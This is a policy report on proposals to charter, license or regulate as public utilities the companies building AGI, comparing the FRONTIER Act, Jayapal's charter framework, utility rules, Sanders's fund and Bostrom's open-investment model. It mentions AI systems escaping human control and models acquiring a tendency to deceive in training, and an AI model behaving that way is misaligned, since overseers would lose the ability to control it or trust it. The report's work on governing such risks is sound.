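# Federal Charters and Public-Utility Regulation for AGI Developers

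## Charters, licences and utility regulation explained

A federal charter is a grant from the United States government that creates a corporation, or permits one to do a named kind of business, on stated conditions. Public-utility regulation imposes special duties on electricity, railroad, telephone and similar companies because their customers cannot do without the service and often cannot get it elsewhere. Some legislators and scholars want to apply one or both to the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work that people can do. These companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As of December 2026, none of them needs a federal charter or licence to train or release a model.

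### Four kinds of federal involvement

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, and it exists only because a government has created it. In the United States that government is normally a state, and Congress has never passed a general incorporation law for ordinary businesses. The founders file a short certificate with a state office and pay a fee. The office does not check whether they are competent or whether the business is dangerous, and the certificate can usually give the company's purpose as any lawful activity. The law of that state then governs relations among the directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. For example, if a company with laboratories in San Francisco is incorporated in Delaware, Delaware law determines what its directors owe to its shareholders.

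People use the phrase "federal charter" loosely, and four different arrangements hide behind it.

Federal incorporation means forming a company under federal law instead of state law. National banks are the familiar example. Under a Civil War-era statute, a bank's organisers apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury Department, which reviews their business plan, capital and managers before it lets the bank open. Federal law then governs matters that Delaware law would otherwise govern, including who may sit on the board.

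A federal licence controls an activity and does not affect the company's state incorporation. A television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, and the operator of a reactor needs one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the agency revokes the licence, the company still exists and may do something else. A company created by a federal charter would not survive losing it. For national banks, a charter from the Comptroller of the Currency serves both functions, creating the bank and permitting it to do banking business.

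A special charter is a statute that Congress passes for one company. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962, for example, provided for a single firm, Comsat, whereas any qualified group can apply to open a national bank. Fannie Mae, which buys home mortgages from lenders, also has a special charter. It is a government-sponsored enterprise, a privately owned company that Congress charters for a public purpose. Congress can fit a special charter closely to the job, but the company then needs Congress for every change to it, and so always has a reason to lobby.

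The Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates electricity in the American South, is a government corporation, meaning that the government owns it and it has no private shareholders. Congress created it by special statute too, so such a statute does not reveal who owns a company. Readers can instead check who holds the equity and who receives any profit.

A drafter can combine these four approaches. A licence can impose much of what people hope to get from federal incorporation, such as qualifications for directors or limits on who may own shares. Broadcasters, for example, are incorporated under state law, but federal communications law limits their foreign ownership. Any of the four can also include prudential supervision, in which officials continuously examine a firm's condition and management to prevent failure, not only to punish it. Without supervision, the government reviews a chartered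 company only once, when it applies for the charter.

### What makes a business a public utility

A company's utility status does not depend on which government incorporated it. Most electricity companies are incorporated by states and regulated by state commissions, while national banks have federal charters and set most of their own prices.

The law has covered far more than power and water. Railroads, telegraphs, grain elevators, wharves, slaughterhouses and even blacksmiths who shod horses have all come under it at some time. The test for inclusion, wrote the Vanderbilt law professor Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, was never mechanical, and worked more like a family resemblance than a checklist. Two features matter most. The business supplies an input that many other activities depend on, usually a service that customers cannot store or resell. And something weakens competition.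 Sitaraman lists four such things:

- natural monopoly or oligopoly, where one firm or a few can serve the whole demand most cheaply;
- network effects, where the service gains value as more people use it;
- functional monopoly, where a customer has no real alternative at the point of sale or would pay too much to switch;
- a need for firms in the same business to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

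Frontier AI fits the "essential input" part of this description better than the "weak competition" part. Firms in many industries build on the models, but several developers sell competing models and customers can often switch between them. However, few companies can pay for frontier training, and Sitaraman's list includes oligopolies, which are markets with only a few firms. How well the description fits may also differ between chips, data centres, models and applications. Sitaraman treats the choice of layer as one of the two large questions in applying utility law to AI, along with which tools to use.

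Five duties recur in utility law, though few industries have carried all of them at full strength:

- Serve all comers. The company may not turn away a customer who will pay and follow reasonable rules.
- Do not discriminate. Customers in the same position get the same terms, so a railroad may not give one oil refiner a secret rebate.
- Charge approved prices. Under rate-of-return regulation, the usual method, the regulator lets the company recover its approved costs plus a percentage on its rate base, the value of the capital assets on which it may earn a return. A company with $2 billion of yearly costs, a $10 billion rate base and an allowed return of 9% may collect $2.9 billion from its customers.
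- Accept controlled entry. A new firm needs the regulator's permission to start, and an existing one often needs permission to stop.
- Respect structural separation, a rule that a company in one line of business may not own businesses in certain others. Congress in 1906 barred railroads from hauling most goods that they produced themselves, because a railroad that also mined coal could starve rival mines of freight cars.

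Sitaraman sorts the aims of these duties into industrial policy (building a reliable system everywhere), fair commercial practice, and social goals such as universal access. These aims do not include protecting strangers from a catastrophic accident. That omission matters for AI safety, and the duty to serve all comers can even work against safety. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security holes in software, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An unqualified duty to serve would have forbidden that limit. A drafter who borrows the duty therefore has to write an exception for dangerous capabilities and assign someone to check that developers do not use it to shut out competitors.

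### Three yardsticks

Three yardsticks serve for judging both the American precedents and any scheme for AI that copies them.

Fidelity to mission means that an institution keeps doing what its founding law set out, even when something else would be more lucrative or convenient. The usual failure is mission drift, in which another purpose gradually replaces the founding one. This drift can rarely be dated, so the evidence has to come from comparing the statute with what the organisation later did.

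Freedom from capture means avoiding both regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public, and political capture, in which officials use their power over a company to reward friends, punish critics or win elections. Both are hard to prove. Utility regulation can benefit businesses while also serving the public, which is why, Sitaraman notes, some people call the field antimonopoly law while others attribute all of it to capture. A regulated firm's profits are therefore weak evidence of capture, much weaker than a regulator departing from its statute to the firm's advantage.

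Assessing innovation means looking at the chartered company and everyone around it, including the rivals a licence keeps out and the customers who build on the service. A scheme can do well by one measure and badly by another. For example, a protected monopoly can afford to keep expensive promises because no competitor undercuts it, but it also has no competitor forcing it to improve.

### How the law treats frontier developers in December 2026

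State corporate law sets the basic structure of AGI developers. Google's parent company and Meta are ordinary business corporations. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI moved its business into the same form in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. The form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel them, because Delaware's statute lets only shareholders with a sufficient stake, and not members of the public harmed by a breach, sue to enforce the balancing duty.

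Three states have added safety statutes aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which, unlike the other two, requires independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws in general. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But the administration has so far tried to override state law through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points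 out.

Federal oversight of the models themselves is mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models before release under agreements with developers. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns.

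Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second voluntary channel. A developer may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarking of cyber capability. Such a test would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance" or permits. The Congressional Research Service saw the weak points as developers' freedom to decline, narrow criteria and too short a review. Although this review is voluntary, the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend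 access to a model.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to four layers of control: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company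 could satisfy it differently. The accord's text states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Several bills would replace parts of this with binding law. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, with each tier also carrying the duties of those below it. Developers fall into the lowest tier based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the higher tiers add tests of revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

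| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
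| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain a federally licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The bill would require licences for the verification organisations that inspect developers, but not for the developers themselves. A developer would register, but it would not need permission to train or release a model. The verification organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days on a full written finding, renewable on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have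 to justify the order, whereas under a licence the applicant must normally show fitness before starting.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official who runs the scheme raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the coverage to those models.

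Two other bills are narrower. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime", because the agency could neither block the release nor compel a fix. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the largest systems, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) contrasts those limits with a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.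 OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before the bill was introduced.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and the FRONTIER Act is changing as a result. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and this bar would affect the California, New York and Illinois statutes. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a version that would let more protective state laws survive, though she had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a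 Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

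## What the current proposals for AI developers would require

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals would leave frontier developers privately owned, incorporated under state law and free to train models without permission. Four other proposals would change who authorizes these companies to operate, how they treat their customers or who owns them. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, wants every AI company to hold a federal charter. Sitaraman and a co-author, Tejas Narechania, would impose public-utility duties on parts of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would move half of the shares in large AI companies into a public fund. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AI developers as ordinary corporations but open their shares to investors worldwide, a model he calls Open Global Investment.

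| Question | Jayapal's charter | Utility approach | Sanders's fund | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Every "AI company", with no definition yet | Chip, cloud and model companies; light duties for applications | Companies with $200 million or more of yearly AI receipts | Companies building AGI |
| Who grants permission? | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for the rest | A regulator, wherever lawmakers choose to require a licence | Nobody; the bill is a tax | Nobody; government sets safety rules |
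| On what conditions? | Board seats, separation, government testing, a shutdown power | Equal treatment, separation, compatibility between services | Hand over 50% of equity | Follow the safety rules; admit foreign shareholders |
| Who owns the company? | Private shareholders | Private shareholders, with a public cloud alongside | The public fund and private shareholders, half each | Private shareholders in many countries |
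| Who sets prices? | The company, within limits | The company, on equal terms for all; sometimes the regulator | The company | The company |
| How does permission end? | After ten years without reapproval, or for violations | As the licence provides | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Almost none of the proposals in the table include rate-of-return regulation, the best-known part of utility law. People who call for treating AI as a utility today mostly mean rules on access and ownership.

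### Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal released her framework for a national charter system on October 1, 2026. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes it as combining the constant oversight and structural separation of a national bank charter with the testing that the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

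As of November 28, the framework was an outline that had not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal was due to discuss it at a conference on December 1, but no report of an introduction had appeared by December 4. Its prospects now depend on the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by the count of Lau and colleagues. That is fewer than the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

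**Coverage.** The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how it would apply to a company like Amazon, which rents out computing power, sells access to other developers' models through Bedrock, develops its own Nova models and runs an online store. If all of Amazon counts as an AI company, it would have to give up either retail or AI. If only the unit that builds Nova counts, drafters would still have to decide whether Amazon may own that unit. A broad enough definition would also cover a hospital that adapts a model it has bought.

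Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide for smaller ones, and both groups would need reapproval every ten years. This differs from bank chartering, since Congress does not vote on individual national banks. For the largest developers, the process looks more like the special charters of Comsat and Fannie Mae, and would create the same permanent reason to lobby. Even Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, an earlier bill to put very large companies under federal charters, left the granting to an office in the Commerce Department. The $1 billion threshold depends on what investors will pay for a company, which can be a poor guide to what its models can do.

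The authority would charter the smaller companies, oversee compliance, and manage federal testing. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Charter fees would fund it, so it would not have to seek appropriations every year, but its budget would come from the companies it supervises.

Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, and would have to recognise and bargain with a union. The certificates may matter more than the board seats, because on a board of eleven the other eight directors could always outvote these three, while an executive who knowingly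 signs a false statement risks prison. But a prosecutor could prove a certificate false only if the safety standards were precise, and nobody has written such standards yet.

**Structural separation.** A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. A chartered company would have to stay out of search engines and social networks, and could not own a bank, retailer, drug maker or certain other businesses. The framework would also ban interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals, and companies that used market dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face separation orders. Jayapal has worked on this idea since at least 2021, when she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act to keep dominant online platforms out of businesses that gave them conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved that bill.

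Read literally, these rules would break up Google, which designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and runs a search engine. Meta would have to choose between its models and its social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other businesses to give up, but neither could own its data centres. The ban on cross-equity stakes would also threaten Microsoft's holding in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic.

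The effect of separation on AI safety depends on why companies take risks. Jayapal's office blames a "race to the bottom" among a handful of technology giants, and she expects more responsible models to appear once their dominance ends. That could happen, but a larger number of independent developers, each with less money and no other business to fall back on, might race harder.

**Testing.** Developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before release. Government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing the systems in use. Jayapal's own article, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), would also ban the deployment of models with catastrophic risks, which she extends to any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help to build weapons of mass destruction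 or "facilitate crime". Read literally, the last phrase would ban nearly every capable model, since any model that can write a fluent letter can help someone commit fraud. A workable ban would have to depend on how much a model adds to what criminals can already do.

Approval before release would also come too late to prevent accidents with unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach. Preventing those would require an earlier check, for instance before a developer lets a new model act on its own inside the company.

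Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown capability that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and only after making a determination about it. Inspectors could act faster, but a mistaken or politically motivated order would also take effect faster. The bill would therefore need to specify who reviews such an order and how soon.

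Executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offences. A company could also lose its charter, which Common Dreams likens to a death penalty for corporations. If the charter worked as a licence for companies that states had already incorporated, revoking it would not formally dissolve them. But the practical effect would be much the same for most of them, because the separation rules would leave them with little other business.

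AI companies could not use copyrighted works, trade secrets or personal likenesses without permission and compensation, and certain uses of location, shopping and health data would be banned. Surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge each customer a different price, would be illegal. Employers could not force staff to train the systems meant to replace them. A Monopoly Data Tax on certain uses of data and civil penalties would fund AI Bonds, which are payments to Americans.

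Jayapal's office says the proposal combines all this in one measure because lobbyists have defeated single-issue technology bills by dividing the people who would benefit from them. But each added subject brings its own opponents and congressional committee. Some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

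**State law.** States could adopt stricter protections, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would do nearly the opposite. A national bank charter also shields its holder from many state rules.

### Utility rules for chips, cloud, models and applications

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman notes that commentators in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and at Reuters have also suggested treating AI as a public utility. People with such different interests can all call AI a utility because the term does not commit them to any particular duty. A company can sell its product by the meter, for example, without agreeing to let a commission set the price.

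Sitaraman and Narechania give the detailed version in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, with each layer depending on the one before it. They argue that utility rules prevent abuses by shaping the market in advance, whereas antitrust law applies after harm has occurred and requires someone to sue in each case.

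At the bottom of the AI supply chain, a few companies control the supply of chips. When Sitaraman and Narechania's brief appeared in 2023, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. Taiwan's TSMC manufactured them, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest circuits, which cost $150 million to $200 million each. The brief would require chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally, at least while chips are scarce. American law could impose that duty on Nvidia much more easily than on a factory in Taiwan or an equipment maker in the Netherlands.

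Proponents of structural separation see the best case for it in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market, and fees for moving data out, multi-year contracts and staff trained on one system make it expensive for customers to leave. A cloud company with a stake in a developer also has a reason to favour it. Microsoft, for instance, could give OpenAI better access to Azure than it gives OpenAI's competitors.

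Separation would force Microsoft to give up one of its two interests, while a non-discrimination rule would let it keep both but require it to offer everyone the same terms at published, uniform prices. Sitaraman and Narechania consider separation easier to administer because a regulator can readily see whether a company owns a forbidden business, whereas favouritism in delivery dates, technical support or the queue for scarce chips can be hard to detect. But separation would also eliminate any efficiency gained from designing chips, data centres and models together, some of which a non-discrimination rule would preserve.

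The proposals also include interoperability rules, which would make it practical to train a model on one company's cloud and run it on another's, much as people can keep their phone numbers when they change telephone companies. Licensing could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must, which would help officials find out who is training a large model. Asad Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025) combines separation, neutrality and interoperability rules with a proposal to designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

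Sitaraman and Narechania propose a public option, a government cloud that would sell computing at a set price and compete with private clouds. The familiar comparison is the Postal Service, which delivers parcels alongside private couriers.

The main worry in the model layer is that a developer sells access to its model while also selling applications that compete with its customers' products. For example, a developer with its own coding assistant could raise prices for a start-up whose rival assistant runs on the developer's model, delay the start-up's access to new features, or cut it off. *AI Neutrality* (January 2026), by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, proposes a rule like net neutrality, under which internet providers must treat all websites alike.

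A rule requiring developers to treat customers equally is easier to reconcile with safety than a duty to serve everyone, because a developer could comply while withholding a dangerous capability from all customers. The rule would still need an exception for staged releases to chosen partners, as with Mythos Preview.

Sitaraman and Narechania also consider requiring licences for certain models, and they list three traditional reasons for restricting entry to an industry. First, restricting entry can ensure safety, as with nuclear plants. Second, it can prevent wasteful duplication, as when American railroads built competing lines at great expense and then went bankrupt or merged. Third, it can support universal service, because competitors otherwise crowd into the cheap, profitable areas and neglect the costly ones. Only the safety reason addresses catastrophic risk from AGI. Refusing licences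 to prevent duplication would protect existing developers from newcomers, so a drafter who wants licensing for safety should leave duplication out of the criteria for refusing an application.

Application makers would have the lightest duties. They might have to register with the model or cloud company they use, so that officials could trace dangerous behaviour to its source.

*After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt white paper from March 2026, proposes many of the same tools for Congress to use if the investment boom collapses. The government would turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, protect workers, curb financial engineering and pass a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. Utility-style regulation would follow. Data centres would presumably be cheaper to acquire after a crash and their owners less able to resist, but the plan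 would not apply if the boom continued.

### Public ownership and open shareholding

Sanders's proposal would change who owns AI companies but would not require them to get permission to operate. A summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a tax that companies would pay in shares. A company with annual receipts of at least $200 million from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics would give up 50% of its outstanding equity, in exact proportion to its existing mix of ownership interests. This requirement appears designed to stop a company from paying entirely in non-voting stock. The Treasury would transfer the shares to the fund, which an independent commission would oversee.

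Sanders estimates that this one-time tax would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). That estimate implies that the companies covered are worth about $14 trillion together. The fund would be smaller if their share prices fell in response to the tax.

Office of Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require some companies to split off their AI business before being taxed. The tax would then apply only to the new AI company. If Google were such a company, the public would own half of its AI business and none of its search engine. Unlike Jayapal's framework, this is a bill, although Sanders has found it hard to win support for it. On December 2 he told the Senate that AI is a national emergency, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

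Owning half of the equity could give the fund enough votes to insist on safety measures that other shareholders would reject. But the fund would also gain whenever the companies earned more, so a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares would have a financial reason to approve a profitable model that its own testers had doubts about. Keeping the testers independent of the commission would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because Congress and the president would still answer to voters who benefited from the fund.

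Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the US Senate in Michigan in 2026, has called for both utility regulation and public ownership. His campaign plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), also contains measures aimed more directly at danger. Chip sellers would have to identify their buyers, and AI would not be allowed to fire weapons autonomously, deny medical care, or make hiring and firing decisions. El-Sayed would also press for a binding treaty that would be triggered by the amount of computing power used and provide authority to pause dangerous development. A treaty could cover developers abroad, whom a US charter would bind only when they did business in the United States. The chip rule is in tension with the equal-service duty that Sitaraman and Narechania propose, though a statute could reconcile them by requiring customers to identify themselves to receive service.

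Bostrom, by contrast, would change existing institutions as little as possible. Under the Open Global Investment model in his 2025 paper, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under safety rules set by the host government, and people and institutions in every country could buy their shares. He compares this with a government project like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a consortium of states like Intelsat. He argues for the model largely on practical grounds. Corporate and property law already exist, companies already know how to raise money, and governments would not have to negotiate a new institution while the technology advanced. Foreign investors with a stake in the leading company might also have less reason to fear its success.

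The weakness of Bostrom's model is that people without savings could not buy shares, so the largest stakes would go to those who are already rich. A small shareholder in Kenya or Brazil would have almost no influence over the company. The host government could still tax, regulate or seize it, so the model depends on that government keeping its promises to foreign investors when breaking them would be most tempting. The model also adds little to safety beyond the rules the government writes, and the other proposals differ on those rules.

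### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing object first that it would be slow. Under Jayapal's framework, Congress would have to approve each company worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would have to wait for a place in a government testing facility. Her office replies that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter the next offence. This is a good argument for checking dangerous models before release, but not for letting Congress decide which companies may exist. An agency with a deadline could do the same work sooner.

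Compliance would also cost the largest companies the least relative to their revenue. An essay in Lawfare about new AI laws in general, not charters, warns that such laws may entrench the dominant companies and delay or shut out newcomers. Once entrenched, companies have less incentive to pursue technology that would disrupt their own business. Jayapal expects her rules to have the opposite effect, since they would also separate AI from the technology giants. Sitaraman adds that utility regulation has often sped up an industry's growth, and that reliable service at fair prices encouraged the businesses that used it to invest.

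Both sides could be right about different clauses. Equal access to cloud computing would make it easier to start an AI company, while charter fees, quarterly certificates and new board seats would make it harder. The FRONTIER Act exempts small developers from its costlier duties. Jayapal's proposal would require every AI company to get a charter, even those with no dangerous model. Exempting companies below a minimum size or capability would remove much of the cost at little risk.

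AI also changes faster than the products that utility commissions have regulated. A commission can set a price for a kilowatt-hour because it is the same from year to year. AI developers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, but the same amount can be worth far more when a better model produces it. A price set after a year of hearings might apply to a model that customers had stopped using. Testing is also difficult because developers keep changing models after release. Requiring new approval for every change would delay security fixes, but if no changes needed approval, the approved model could become a different one.

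Sitaraman answers that public utility regulation was never uniform and that each sector got the tools that suited it. Separation and neutrality rules avoid the pricing problem, since a regulator can check whether two customers received the same terms without deciding what the terms should be. They don't solve the testing problem, so a drafter would still have to define which changes are large enough to require a new approval.

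The Lawfare essay also warns that lawmakers may introduce rules as experiments and never repeal them. Jayapal's ten-year terms apply to each company's charter, so the charter system would continue after a charter expired. Congress could address this objection by giving the statute itself an expiry date.

Introducing his interview with Jayapal in *Organized Money*, Dayen (2026) asks why lawmakers should add regulations if officials do not enforce existing law. Her office answers that under the charter, breaking existing law would also violate the charter and carry mandatory consequences. That would raise the penalty, but an agency already reluctant to bring a case might be even more reluctant if winning could close a large employer.

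Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework by comparing AI companies to banks, pharmaceutical companies and reactor operators. She argues that the government has for generations set conditions these businesses must satisfy before they can open, "and AI companies should be no different". Her examples show that the government can require permission without abolishing an industry, but they are less useful for deciding what to test. Bank examiners can measure capital and drug regulators can demand clinical trials, but there is not yet a comparably established test for whether an AI system will stay under human control.

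## Choosing which companies need a charter, with the record of federal incorporation bills

A charter law has to say which companies need a charter. The proposal from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal covers "every AI company" that does business in the United States, and its $1 billion threshold determines only who grants the charter. Most other drafters want to exempt small companies. They can base the requirement on a company's size, revenue, valuation, computing power used for training (compute) or conduct.

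Banking law bases its charter requirement on conduct, so a firm that takes deposits needs a charter however small it is. This rule works because officials can easily recognize a deposit. Building AGI is harder to identify, so most AI bills use a number as a proxy for danger.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The usual threshold is based on training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that now defines the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should instead cover companies based on their own characteristics, such as yearly research spending. The law could then reach all of a company's dangerous activities.

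They think compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. OpenAI released o1 in the month of the veto, and the model owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to extra computing time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below California's compute threshold. Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or keep training a model after release. Legislators would have to decide which of these operations count, and two states could reach different answers about the same model.

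Some dangers come from a developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own but has no secret information about pathogens, and a weaker model that has such information. Neither would be very dangerous until someone connected them.

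A law could cover developers whose models have a named dangerous ability, instead of relying on a proxy for that ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for it. They also doubt that legislators should regulate how AI is used. Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers dropped in March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems affected hiring, lending, insurance and similar decisions. Read broadly, it would have applied to an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Users can also rarely detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

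Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on developing models with broad, human-like abilities. The amount is only illustrative. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the level of the company, they point out, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. This approach also makes it easier to deal with the question of when a changed model counts as a new one, because a covered developer could report at regular intervals on new abilities in any of its systems, regardless of what they are called.

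A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer for regulating developers behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to many of them, but they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

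Spending is also hard to measure. A cloud company that trains on its own chips can choose the price it charges its AI unit, so the same training run might cost $600 million on its books and $1.2 billion on a rival's. But auditors have long experience with internal prices and very little with counting training operations.

Congress has been moving towards a mixture of tests. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act put its heaviest duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms it would have covered. Smaller frontier developers would still have had reporting duties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later the sponsors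 cut the revenue figure for large developers to $50 million and added the test of AI spending. The new version covers a laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much, but a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

### Federal charter bills in the Progressive Era

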